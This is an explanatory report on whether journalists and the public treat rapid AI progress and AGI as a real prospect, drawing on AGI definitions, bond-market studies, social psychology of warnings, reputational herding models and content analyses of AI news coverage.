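# Whether journalists and the public take rapid AI progress seriously, and what it costs them to do so

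## What it means to take rapid AI progress seriously

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to computer systems that do work people otherwise need their minds for, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, it and a few rivals, chiefly Anthropic and Google, have kept releasing stronger general-purpose models. Some of the people who build these models, along with some outside researchers and forecasters, hold the rapid-progress view, which is that AI will match or surpass human ability across most intellectual work within years rather than many decades. There is a fair amount of evidence, most of it American or British, on whether journalists and the public treat this as a real prospect and whether doing so harms their reputations. But "taking it seriously" can mean several things, and people easily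 mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of late 2026, the length of the software tasks that frontier models could finish in half of their attempts had been doubling every three to four months since 2024. It also reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that models did much worse at open-ended work, and that expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

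### AGI, superintelligence and self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though people who use the term agree on little beyond that. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined it in a 1997 paper that few people read. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as a name for systems that could take on many kinds of problems, unlike the single-task programs of the day.

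*Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes how companies then adopted the term and changed its meaning. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". A later contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees a "straightforwardly commercial logic" in that definition. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed another test to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had already arrived, but added that nobody had said the company must stay that valuable.

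Researchers have tried to do better by borrowing from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and adapts human test batteries to score models in ten areas. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Long-term memory was among the weakest areas. Newer models have since replaced both. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also list ten faculties, including reasoning, learning and social cognition. They propose testing a model and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same unpublished tasks in each faculty, then reporting what share of those adults the model beats. They think a model that falls below the median person in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work.

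These definitions measure different things, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that more evidence about what models can do will not settle whether they are AGI. Its example is a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Readers largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. The dispute has since reached *Nature*, which ran an essay claiming that AGI had arrived and then a short rebuttal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the rebuttal, argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. The linguist Emily Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she holds that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and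 has served as a marketing term since 1956. So a reporter who writes that AGI is nowhere in sight and an engineer who thinks it is two years off may not disagree about what any model can do.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Fortune (2025), explaining it to business readers, called it "a vague term", and Kahn notes that the popular imagination often conflates it with AGI, although most researchers regard the two as separate milestones. Much of the case for expecting superintelligence soon after AGI rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the work of building better AI, which then speeds up that work further. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, appealed to a mild form of this idea in his July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which mentions "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and describes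 superintelligence as "now in sight". Kapoor and his co-authors also take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they want it tested on messy, open-ended research, because most existing tests use tasks whose success a computer can easily check.

### Three claims that people run together

A news story about AI may include the claims that AI is improving fast, that AGI or superintelligence is near, and that the outcome may be catastrophic. Many informed people accept some of these claims but not others, though the three are often presented as if readers must accept or reject them all.

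Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they reject the idea that superintelligence will arrive and remake society by itself, because they think the pace will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. For example, a drug that AI designs in a day still has to go through clinical trials. Kapoor and Narayanan had made the point more bluntly the year before in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *AI as Normal Technology* says AI's large effects will unfold over decades and dismisses superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

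Nvidia's Jensen Huang believes that AGI has arrived but rejects the idea that AI will cause a catastrophe. In May 2026 he called it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI threatens humanity's existence (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). In September he declared on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had reached AGI. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so at least one of these opinions helps his business and neither hurts it, and neither is much of a guide to the facts. But they do show that someone can hold both opinions without contradiction.

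In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) fears AI-generated pathogens, wars that AI-made disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He attributes these dangers to people giving power to machines that are "too unreliable", not to machines being "too smart". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, written a day later, he grants that superintelligence will presumably come eventually but still finds human extinction implausible. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, in the newsletter Transformer, argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without being AGI, because an expert who wants to make a bioweapon needs a model that is very good at biology, even if it is mediocre at everything else.

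Marcus's position also shows the difference between existential risk and other catastrophic risks. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A person can dread lesser catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a crippled power grid, while thinking extinction is very unlikely.

A similar distinction applies to "near". Williams separates expectations about direction from expectations about speed and scale, and argues that the best sceptical arguments challenge only speed and scale. According to these arguments, self-improvement may be slower, and superintelligence more uneven, than enthusiasts think. A columnist who writes "not for thirty years" can sound as dismissive as one who writes "never", but has conceded a great deal about direction. Both are discounting near-term advanced AI, which here means giving it a low probability or giving it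 little weight as news. A newsroom can give it little weight as news without ever having considered how probable it is.

### Attention, belief and action

Taking rapid AI progress "seriously" sometimes means paying attention to it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, for example, complains that the political left has "largely refused to engage seriously with AI". This is a complaint about neglect, and someone could answer it by engaging with AI and concluding that the whole thing is overblown. Counts of how many articles mention AGI, in which outlets and how prominently, measure this kind of attention. They cannot measure belief, since an article that ridicules the prospect of AGI adds as much to the count as one that warns of it.

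Taking AGI seriously can also mean thinking it likely. Polls and forecasts measure this by asking people for dates or probabilities. Respondents may give the same answer while defining AGI differently, since one may picture a clever assistant and another a machine that outthinks all of humanity. The answers also show only what people think when an interviewer has raised the subject.

Taking rapid AI progress seriously can also mean acting on it, by changing a career, a vote, a law or an investment. But people can act without expecting rapid progress. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely and does not expect near-future machines to be too clever, yet he wants a public boycott of generative AI because he rates the chance of a dystopia as high and sees no serious plan for preventing one. People can also expect rapid progress and do nothing about it, just as someone can agree with a life-insurance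 leaflet and then throw it away.

Economists have looked in the bond market for signs that investors are staking money on rapid AI progress. If investors expected AI to make nearly everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation). Investors who doubted they would live to spend their savings would also push rates up. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, reckons that each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real rates, so the 10% annual growth that some AI executives talk about would mean real rates near 10%. Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but are nowhere near that level.

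*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields before and after 30 release dates for new AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term bonds fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases at which forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, moved their date for general AI earlier. Because these bonds have no direct connection with AI companies, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

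Bond yields fell on average around AI releases, although the simple theory predicts that good news about AI should raise them. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, the average fall corresponds to investors lowering either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. An extreme outcome here means extinction or an abundance so complete that money stops mattering. Halperin interprets the falls as disappointment, but they cluster around the releases that forecasters found most encouraging. Other economists suggest that AI's gains will go to wealthy people who save much of them in safe bonds, or that AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that the cumulative effect shrinks to almost nothing once the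 sample includes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Investors are probably reacting to something in AI news, but it isn't yet clear from the bond market which belief is moving them. Bond yields are also a poor measure of public opinion, because people who invest more money have more influence on them.

### The people concerned, and some terms for what they do

Technology reporters cover AI companies regularly. General reporters, presenters and editors deal with AI when it becomes wider news, and editors also decide how much coverage it gets. Columnists and newsletter writers can say what they think will happen, as Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* did in March 2025 in a column headed "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready". The industry's critics write for the press and serve as its sources, but they disagree with one another. Bender doubts that "AI" refers to anything,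 while Marcus expects superintelligence one day. The public hears from all these groups and increasingly uses AI products.

The story an audience gets depends partly on who writes it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which combines millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, describes frames as schemas through which people interpret events together, and "framing contests" as struggles in which journalists, professionals and others push the schemas they favor. The same event can be framed as business, danger or hype, for example. Huang's declarations set off a small contest of this kind. At *Fortune*, Kahn, the AI editor, treated the March one as a puzzle about definitions, while Roytburg, who covered macroeconomics, treated the September one as a puzzle about share prices. To the trade site TechSpot (2026),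 it sounded like a man "trying to sell more Nvidia chips". These are all reasonable stories, but none is mainly about whether machines can now do most of what people's minds can do.

Frames concern the kind of story journalists tell. Agenda-setting is the influence that the amount of news coverage has on which issues people think are important, whatever their opinions on those issues. If coverage has this influence, it makes an issue more salient, meaning that the issue is on people's minds more. Salience is different from what people say when asked about an issue, since a person may tell a pollster that AI worries them a great deal but rarely think about it otherwise.

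Social cost is the ridicule, lost standing or lost work that follows from expressing a view. Disagreement alone does not count, nor does losing an argument. It can be mild, as when Williams affectionately calls believers in imminent superintelligence "the crazy AI people" in an essay arguing that they are right about the direction AI is heading. Skeptics can face it too, as when colleagues write off a critic for insisting that models cannot do what they plainly do.

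## Theories of why believing a warning can cost a person standing

People are less likely to react to a possible danger when those around them seem calm. The best-known demonstration is a smoke experiment that psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968 in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Writers on AI have used it to explain why so few people act on warnings about the technology.

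### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room, supposedly before an interview about life at an urban university. Whitish smoke then began to puff through a vent in the wall. The experimenters gave the students six minutes to report it, by which time the smoke was thick enough to obscure their vision. Some students sat alone. Others sat with two of the experimenters' accomplices, who looked at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires. The rest sat in threes, with no accomplices.

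Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Only one of the ten who sat with accomplices did. In the groups of three, someone reported it in three of the eight groups. If the students in these groups had acted independently and had each been as likely to report the smoke as those who sat alone, only one group in 64 would have failed to report it.

*Beyond fire alarms*, by Katja Grace (2021), who runs the research group AI Impacts, points out that the students who stayed put said they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they were too embarrassed to run. They suggested steam, air-conditioning vapor or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. So calm companions may have changed what the students believed as well as what they were willing to show, which is roughly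 how Latané and Darley interpreted the result. In the same way, a reporter with unworried colleagues might become sincerely skeptical about AGI without fearing ridicule.

In another of their experiments, students heard someone having what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. Those who thought four other people could also hear it were slower and less likely to help, even though none of those people could see how they responded. Diffusion of responsibility explains this better than embarrassment does. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* describes it as people doing less because they assume somebody else will step in. In the press, this would mean general reporters leaving AGI to the technology desk, and the technology desk leaving it to specialist newsletters.

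The smoke experiment used small samples, but *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the many later studies and found that people are generally less likely to help when others are present. The effect is weaker when people think the situation is dangerous. In an experiment by Fischer, reported in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. If the same holds for AI, calm colleagues should have a large effect while the evidence is ambiguous and almost none once the danger is plain.

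### Whether AI will ever have a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the danger from AI will not become obvious in time. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades, starts from the smoke experiment and asks what a fire alarm adds. Most alarms are false, so a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else hears it too, so people can walk out without looking foolish.

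Yudkowsky infers that people who hesitate over AI often mistake worry about what others will think of them for uncertainty about whether AGI is near. To test this, he asks them to imagine that they and everyone else believe there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and that everyone agrees on what to do about it. If acting feels much easier in that case, doubt about the date was not what held them back.

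He doesn't expect any event to create that agreement, because experts have been bad at foreseeing breakthroughs, even ones they were about to make. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. People will also be able to dispute any sign of AGI. When a computer beats the world champion at a game, for example, they can reply that the game was easier than it looked.

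Yudkowsky argues that social pressure affects experts' forecasts of AI progress. He recalls a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers. One group, asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance of this happening within 44 years. Another group, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to a sense of which answers are respectable. But commenters on his essay pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about several particular jobs, which may have pushed their final date later.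 The panel is stronger evidence than the survey, but it shows that the experts had been overconfident rather than that they were afraid of looking foolish.

His prediction has held up fairly well. The online explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has managed them all, and people still don't generally agree that AGI is imminent. When Jensen Huang said that AGI had already arrived, people argued about the definition.

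Grace accepts that fear of judgment slows people down but doubts that anyone needs a fire alarm, because even real ones don't work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed British rerun of the smoke experiment that also had an alarm ringing, the woman who was alone jumped up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. Grace thinks that when an alarm does empty a building, it is often because someone in authority orders people to leave, the noise is unbearable, or people were asleep and hadn't noticed the fire.

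Grace thinks people usually deal with an ambiguous danger by talking about it. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, someone else says yes, a third person goes to look, and the group's concern either grows or dies away. Scientists became worried about the ozone layer and gene splicing in much this way, with a few people raising the matter early and putting up with the embarrassment. So Grace expects the awkwardness to ease gradually as evidence accumulates and more people speak up, whereas Yudkowsky expects it to last almost until AGI arrives.

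She also questions whether fear is what people are hiding. She would find it just as hard to leave a silent room to collect hundred-dollar bills falling outside the window, or to wear a cape in public. If people are ashamed of looking frightened, a reporter should lose standing for predicting an AI catastrophe but not for predicting an AI utopia on the same date. If they are ashamed of standing out, a reporter should lose standing for either prediction, and also for staying calm in a newsroom that has begun to panic.

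Grace observes that people are braver when they have something to point to. Saying "have you seen GPT-3 though?" about an impressive new model is easier than saying that AI seems scary. Similarly, a reporter can cite a survey of researchers or a famous scientist's warning to raise the subject without staking personal judgment on it.

### Mistakes about what other people think

Yudkowsky calls what happened in the smoke-filled room pluralistic ignorance, a term the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport introduced in 1931. Strictly, it means that many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others do not. *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, describes a clear case at Princeton University. Students there typically thought other students were more comfortable with the campus's drinking habits than they were themselves,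 which cannot have been true of the average student.

If something similar is happening with AI, many reporters privately think AGI may be near, but each assumes the rest of the newsroom would laugh at the idea. Silence alone doesn't show that this is happening, since people who find AGI implausible don't talk about it either. If it is, the misunderstanding should be fragile, and sharing the results of an anonymous newsroom poll at a meeting might quickly end it.

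In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people fear isolation and so watch which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their side is losing speak up less, which makes it look weaker and discourages more of its supporters. This can happen without anyone being mistaken. She tested the idea by asking people whether they would discuss a controversial topic with a stranger on a long train journey. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who expect AGI soon will speak up less after a run of dismissive stories, and that doubters will do the same after a run of alarming ones.

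The evidence for the spiral of silence is weak. When Jörg Matthes and colleagues pooled 66 studies in 2018, they found a correlation of only about 0.1 between how much support people thought their opinion had and how willing they were to express it. Many of those studies asked people what they would do in an imaginary conversation, such as one on a train, and a columnist who writes under their own name for an employer has more to lose than a train passenger. Even so, anyone who attributes silence about AGI to the spiral should have to show that it is at work.

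### Who counts as serious

The theories so far concern what people are willing to reveal, but someone can also sincerely think that a claim is not worth discussing and that the people who make it are cranks. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called the activity that produces such verdicts "boundary-work". He argued that the line between science and everything else affects who gets authority, jobs and money, and that scientists draw it in different places depending on whom they are competing with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as practical and based on observation when his rivals were clergymen, and as pure and theoretical when they were engineers.

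AI researchers have had good reason to police the boundary of their field. Funding has collapsed more than once after researchers promised too much, and Yudkowsky mentions the bad feeling left by these "AI winters" as one barrier to saying that AGI is close. If boundary-work explains the loss of standing, critics should tend to use labels such as "science fiction" or "cult" instead of counterarguments, and the labels should do the most damage to people without credentials. A prizewinning computer scientist should be able to make a forecast that would discredit a blogger. The people outside the boundary may still be wrong. Gieryn also wrote about phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The anatomists of Edinburgh kept them out of science to protect their own territory, but were also right that phrenology was false.

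In *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), a study of American reporting on Vietnam, the political scientist Daniel Hallin divided the subjects of news into three spheres, according to how journalists treat them. In the sphere of consensus, journalists feel free to take a side because they assume everyone agrees. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they quote both sides and keep their own opinions out. The sphere of deviance contains views that journalists think they may ignore, mock or expose.

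One article about AI can touch all three. The reporter may take it for granted that the technology is improving, quote two economists who disagree about jobs, and describe a person who fears the loss of human control as a member of a curious subculture. A reporter who gives that person the same balanced treatment as the economists will seem to have made a professional error, as if they had given equal time to someone who thinks the moon landing was faked. The reporter can therefore lose standing for seeming to do the job badly, whatever they believe about AI.

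Hallin's account of Vietnam also suggests that disagreement among powerful people moves a subject from one sphere to another. Television coverage of the war grew more critical after officials and politicians in Washington began to disagree about it, and largely reflected their disagreement. If AGI follows the same pattern, reporters will start giving it a balanced hearing when senators and eminent scientists argue about it in public. An impressive new model will change coverage very little if nobody powerful mentions it.

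### Being wrong in company

Dismissing a warning can also be a sensible career move. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". The economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled this idea in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990).

In their model, able managers tend to receive the same information because it reflects something true, while poor managers receive noise. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. When two managers make the same choice, onlookers take this as a sign that both are able, even if the choice turns out badly, since one unlucky surprise could have misled every able manager at once. A manager who fails alone looks like one who received noise. The second manager to choose therefore has a reason to copy the first, even against their own information.

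The model fits reporters on the same subject reasonably well, because they get many of the same briefings and their editors compare their stories with what rivals have published. It fits less well in one respect, because journalism gives its best prizes to people who were right when everybody else was wrong.

An illustrative example with made-up numbers shows how strong the effect could be. A reporter has a credence *p* that AGI is coming soon, meaning that the reporter thinks its probability is *p*. Taking the prospect seriously costs 4 units of reputation if it proves to be a false alarm. Dismissing it costs *M* units if it proves to be real. Being right costs nothing. The expected cost of taking it seriously is then 4(1 − *p*), and the expected cost of dismissing it is *pM*. Taking it seriously is the cheaper choice when

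*p* > 4 / (4 + *M*).

With *M* = 6, the reporter needs a credence above 0.4. But if all the reporter's peers are also dismissing AGI, nobody will stand out for having missed it, so *M* might fall to 1, which raises the threshold to 0.8. If the peers are all warning about AGI instead, everyone will share the blame for a false alarm, so the penalty for one might be only 1. With *M* still at 6, the threshold drops to 1/7, or about 0.14.

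| What the reporter's peers are doing | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting independently | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| All dismissing the prospect | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| All sounding the alarm | 1 | 6 | 0.14 |

A reporter who puts the chance of AGI soon at 70% will keep quiet among dismissive peers, while one who puts it at only 20% will warn about it among alarmed peers.

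Coverage can also flip quickly without anyone learning anything new about AI. Suppose there are eleven such reporters, with credences running from 0.78 down to 0.28 in steps of 0.05. Each peer who sounds the alarm lowers the penalty for a false alarm by 0.3 and raises the penalty for a miss by 0.5, so ten such peers move a reporter from the second row of the table to the third. At first all eleven dismiss the prospect, because even the most convinced is below the 0.8 needed to sound the alarm. Then an editor orders the most convinced reporter to write an alarmed story. The others now need a credence of only 0.71, so the reporter at 0.73 joins in. That lowers the threshold to 0.63, which brings in the reporter at 0.68, and so on until all eleven are sounding the alarm.

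If the other ten had all held credences of 0.70 or less, the process would have stopped after one story. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), arguing that two crowds with almost identical members can behave completely differently. A sudden change in behavior is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change in belief.

The example leaves out timing, which probably favors dismissal. Ridicule for a false alarm can start on the day the story runs, while a wrongly dismissed warning becomes obvious only when AGI arrives, by which time the reporter may have changed jobs. The example also leaves out the readers, since the reporter's calculation is the same whether missing a warning would do the public no harm or a great deal.

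### When bold claims pay

Other researchers think the incentives favor bold claims. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup and three colleagues treat a promise about a technology as helping to bring it about. The promise attracts investors and recruits, and it persuades rivals that they must not fall behind. Once enough people have committed themselves, the engineers have to try to deliver what was promised. Skeptics, such as a fund manager who sat out the boom or an executive without an AI strategy, lose standing during such a period. A reporter who takes the promises seriously can expect interviews with the people making them, and probably prominent front-page coverage.

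Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, extended the argument to people who warn about technology. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about the power of its product but calls the product dangerous instead of beneficial. Such criticism attracts an audience for the critic and also promotes the product. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast interview with Vinsel, applied the idea to talk of AI catastrophe. In 2024, as NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes it, Vinsel also complained that academic critics who say they care about harm and injustice often study fashionable technologies that few people use yet and neglect whatever is hurting people now.

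That complaint applied better to the AI of ten years ago than to chatbots the public already uses. The label "criti-hype" also describes who benefits from a claim and leaves open whether the claim is true. If a company had built something dangerous, warnings about it would still flatter the company. But Vinsel's argument seriously challenges the assumption that warning about AI takes courage, because it implies that the warnings are a good way to get noticed.

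A warning can lower a person's standing with one audience and raise it with another. Grace observes that people care mainly about criticism from their own community, and that once a fear has become associated with one side, members of that side may be more embarrassed not to express it. A newsletter writer whose subscribers expect AGI by 2030 and a general reporter whose colleagues regard AGI as a sales pitch face opposite incentives. The reporter may even lose standing among colleagues for the same article that attracts readers.

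### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Nearly all these theories predict that some people will be reluctant to treat AGI as a real prospect, so evidence of reluctance does little to show which of them are right. Reporters' accounts of being ridiculed can show that taking AGI seriously hurts their standing, but reporters often can't tell why they were ridiculed.

An anonymous survey could help distinguish these theories by asking reporters how likely they think AGI is and how likely they think their colleagues consider it. Pluralistic ignorance requires reporters to underestimate how likely their colleagues consider AGI. Under reputational herding, their guesses could be accurate, because each reporter stays quiet in response to what colleagues publish, regardless of what those colleagues believe. If boundary-work is the main cause, many reporters should call the whole subject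 silly in private, as they do in print.

Knowing which claims and speakers people penalize would also help. Shame about fear predicts a penalty for forecasts of disaster but not for equally bold forecasts of abundance, whereas a general dislike of standing out predicts a penalty for both. Under boundary-work, the penalty should shrink when the speaker has the right credentials. Under the sociology of expectations and criti-hype, the boldest claims should instead get the most prominent coverage, and the reporters who write them up should gain readers and better jobs.

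The timing of changes in coverage can also help test these theories. Grace's account implies that concern rises gradually as evidence accumulates and the first people speak up. Hallin's implies a shift soon after politicians or leading scientists start to disagree in public. Herding implies that many outlets will change their coverage within days of one another, perhaps in response to something specialists already knew. A cluster of stories after a major technical result would be harder to interpret, since the result might have changed people's minds or only given them something to cite for a view they already held.

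Reporters may discount near-term AGI simply because they find the evidence weak. If so, their private and public views should match, and both should change with the evidence, regardless of what their colleagues write. However, students in the smoke-filled room also said they had made up their own minds, and a survey would have found that they sincerely did not believe there was a fire. To distinguish independent judgment from judgment influenced by colleagues, researchers would have to follow the same reporters from one newsroom to another, or run an experiment that varied what reporters learned about their colleagues' opinions.

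## What studies of news text show about the amount and framing of AI coverage

News organizations give AI a great deal of attention and have mostly written about it favorably. Researchers found this through content analysis, in which they collect a large set of articles and record what each one contains, by hand or by computer. They were looking for signs that newsrooms consider advanced AI not worth discussing, which would presumably include ignoring it or making fun of it. But most of the coverage concerns products, companies and fairly ordinary harms, and the studies provide much more evidence about AI in general than about AGI.

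### How much AI news there is

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record, though it covers only *The New York Times*. Fast and Horvitz collected all of the more than three million articles the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016, then selected the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance to AI and its optimism about AI's future, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

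The share of *Times* articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, when the field entered one of its slumps, and was lowest in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz don't know why, though they note that neural networks were making a comeback and that a front-page story had covered a meeting of computer scientists about the long-term future of AI. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting.

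Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) reviewed earlier research in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* and found that several studies date a sharp increase in AI coverage to between 2014 and 2016. In one of them, about 40% of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came in the final year. Another, which followed British and American outlets, found that coverage had declined since 2018.

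Ryazanov and colleagues searched 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, Britain and India, for articles published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They found 5,846 that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 before the launch to 842 after it, a little more than a sixfold increase, although the paper's abstract calls it tenfold. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample appeared before the launch.

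The method may have exaggerated the rise. The researchers found their articles through Google, which may favor recent pages, and one of their three search terms was "ChatGPT", a name the public did not know before the launch. But in most outlets, between a quarter and a half of the later articles did not mention ChatGPT. Those articles alone would have raised the monthly average by more than half.

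In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles published from January 2016 to the end of 2025. Shen found 7,787 that contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words for risk or uncertainty, such as "danger", "fear" and "crisis". Their share of all articles rose roughly 25-fold, from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, and the rise was especially sharp after 2022.

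The count could have risen 25-fold without a matching rise in worry about AI, because business reporters use words like "risk" constantly. If they mentioned AI more often in stories that discussed risk for other reasons, the count would go up even if nobody thought AI was dangerous. After a computer had sorted the articles into 18 topics, Shen read the 20 most typical articles in each topic and checked whether they discussed a harm from AI. In four topics, three or fewer did, and in one of those none did. Shen dropped these four topics from the analysis of share prices, but their articles are still in the 7,787. So the figure is better evidence that AI had become a routine part of business news than that the *Journal* had become alarmed.

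*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) found that Google searches for AI rose along with news coverage of it. The paper used Media Cloud, a service that collects online news from around the world, to track the share of American and Brazilian news texts that mentioned AI from January 2022. The correlations between that share and search frequency were between 0.91 and 0.94. This fits the agenda-setting idea that news coverage directs the public's attention, but it fits equally well with editors noticing what readers were searching for. ChatGPT could also have driven both coverage and searches.

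All these counts stop before 2026, so they don't cover the press response to that year's models or to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. They also include only written news, which leaves out television, including the broadcasts that followed a resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

### The industry's share of the story

Heavy coverage of AI can come from reporters who take it seriously or from companies with something to sell. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, studied eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) mentions smartphones, running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation among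 these, and reports that 12% of the articles referred to Elon Musk.

Of the different sources in the British articles, 33% came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, and 17% were academics. Industry sources outnumbered government ones six to one. The academics were not always independent of the companies. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) counted mentions in major news outlets since 1980 of the 150 most cited AI researchers at universities in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% of researchers with ties to industry received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations.

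In each country, ten researchers also received at least 70% of the news mentions, while more than half of the researchers had never been mentioned. The researchers whom other academics cited most were not the ones reporters quoted most, and a statistical model showed no relationship between the two. In that model, after allowing for citations, career length, field and gender, British researchers with industry ties received an estimated 35 times as many mentions as those without, and Americans about 21 times as many. These estimates are very uncertain, and they don't show that a company job makes someone famous, because technology companies were hiring researchers who were already famous.

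Industry sources have an interest in making AI sound powerful, which matters for explaining how the press treats AGI. In the terms of the sociology of expectations, these sources supply promises and the press passes them on. But a reporter who passes on a promise about a product has not necessarily thought about AGI. In a second paper, *What to expect when you’re expecting robots* (2022), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen did a close reading of British news texts rather than counting them. They argue that the coverage encouraged readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", which they describe as "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem". Outlets created this impression partly through the sources they chose and partly through the comparisons they drew.

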